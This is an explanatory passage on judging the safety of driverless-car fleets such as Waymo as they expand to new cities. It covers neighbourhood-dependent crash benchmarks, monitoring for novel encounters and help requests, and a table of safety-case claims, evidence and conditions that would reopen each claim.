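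The early stages of deployment are often easier than the later ones. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes per mile than the rest of the city. Chen and colleagues found that the human crash benchmark for those early miles was below the city average, and that it rose above the average as the service spread to the busier north-east. A good result in the Sunset would therefore partly reflect the neighbourhood's lower crash risk, and Waymo would have to reweight it for the streets in the next area before using it to justify expansion.

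Failures will be rare, so monitoring has to cover other signals too. The number of new encounter types per 1,000 encounters should fall as the agent gains experience in a place. If it stays level, the distribution of encounter types may have a heavy tail. A rise in requests for help can also be an early sign of a change in the streets or the software, before any failure occurs.

### Safety cases

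A safety case is a written argument that an agent is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Pan and colleagues recommend that it also list changes that would make its evidence out of date, such as a new model or tool. The main steps for the example fleet's move might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions will cause about 11 failures per million miles | The old log, reweighted by a survey of the new city | A different mix of conditions in service |
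| Failure rates carry over from the old city | Supervised driving in the new city | More failures than chance allows |
| Unseen types are rare | A fresh count of types seen once | New types that keep appearing at the same rate |
| The agent recognises novelty and responds safely | Tests on types left out of training, and drills with many simultaneous requests | A missed novelty, or long waits for help |

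Conventional practice is most likely to leave out the row about unseen types. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that industry standards focus on reducing the risk from identified hazards and assume that a human is supervising the vehicle. A driverless car on public roads will meet hazards that nobody identified, and it has no driver to deal with them.

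Waymo has worked in roughly this way for years. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparing simulated collisions with human benchmarks for different severities and operating conditions. In September 2026 Waymo said that its driving system goes through a formal safety review before deployment, and cited a paper that sets out the acceptance criteria. Outsiders can read those criteria, but to judge whether the system meets them in a new city, they would also need the mix of conditions there, the number of types seen once and the number of requests for help. Waymo's published crash statistics include none of these.
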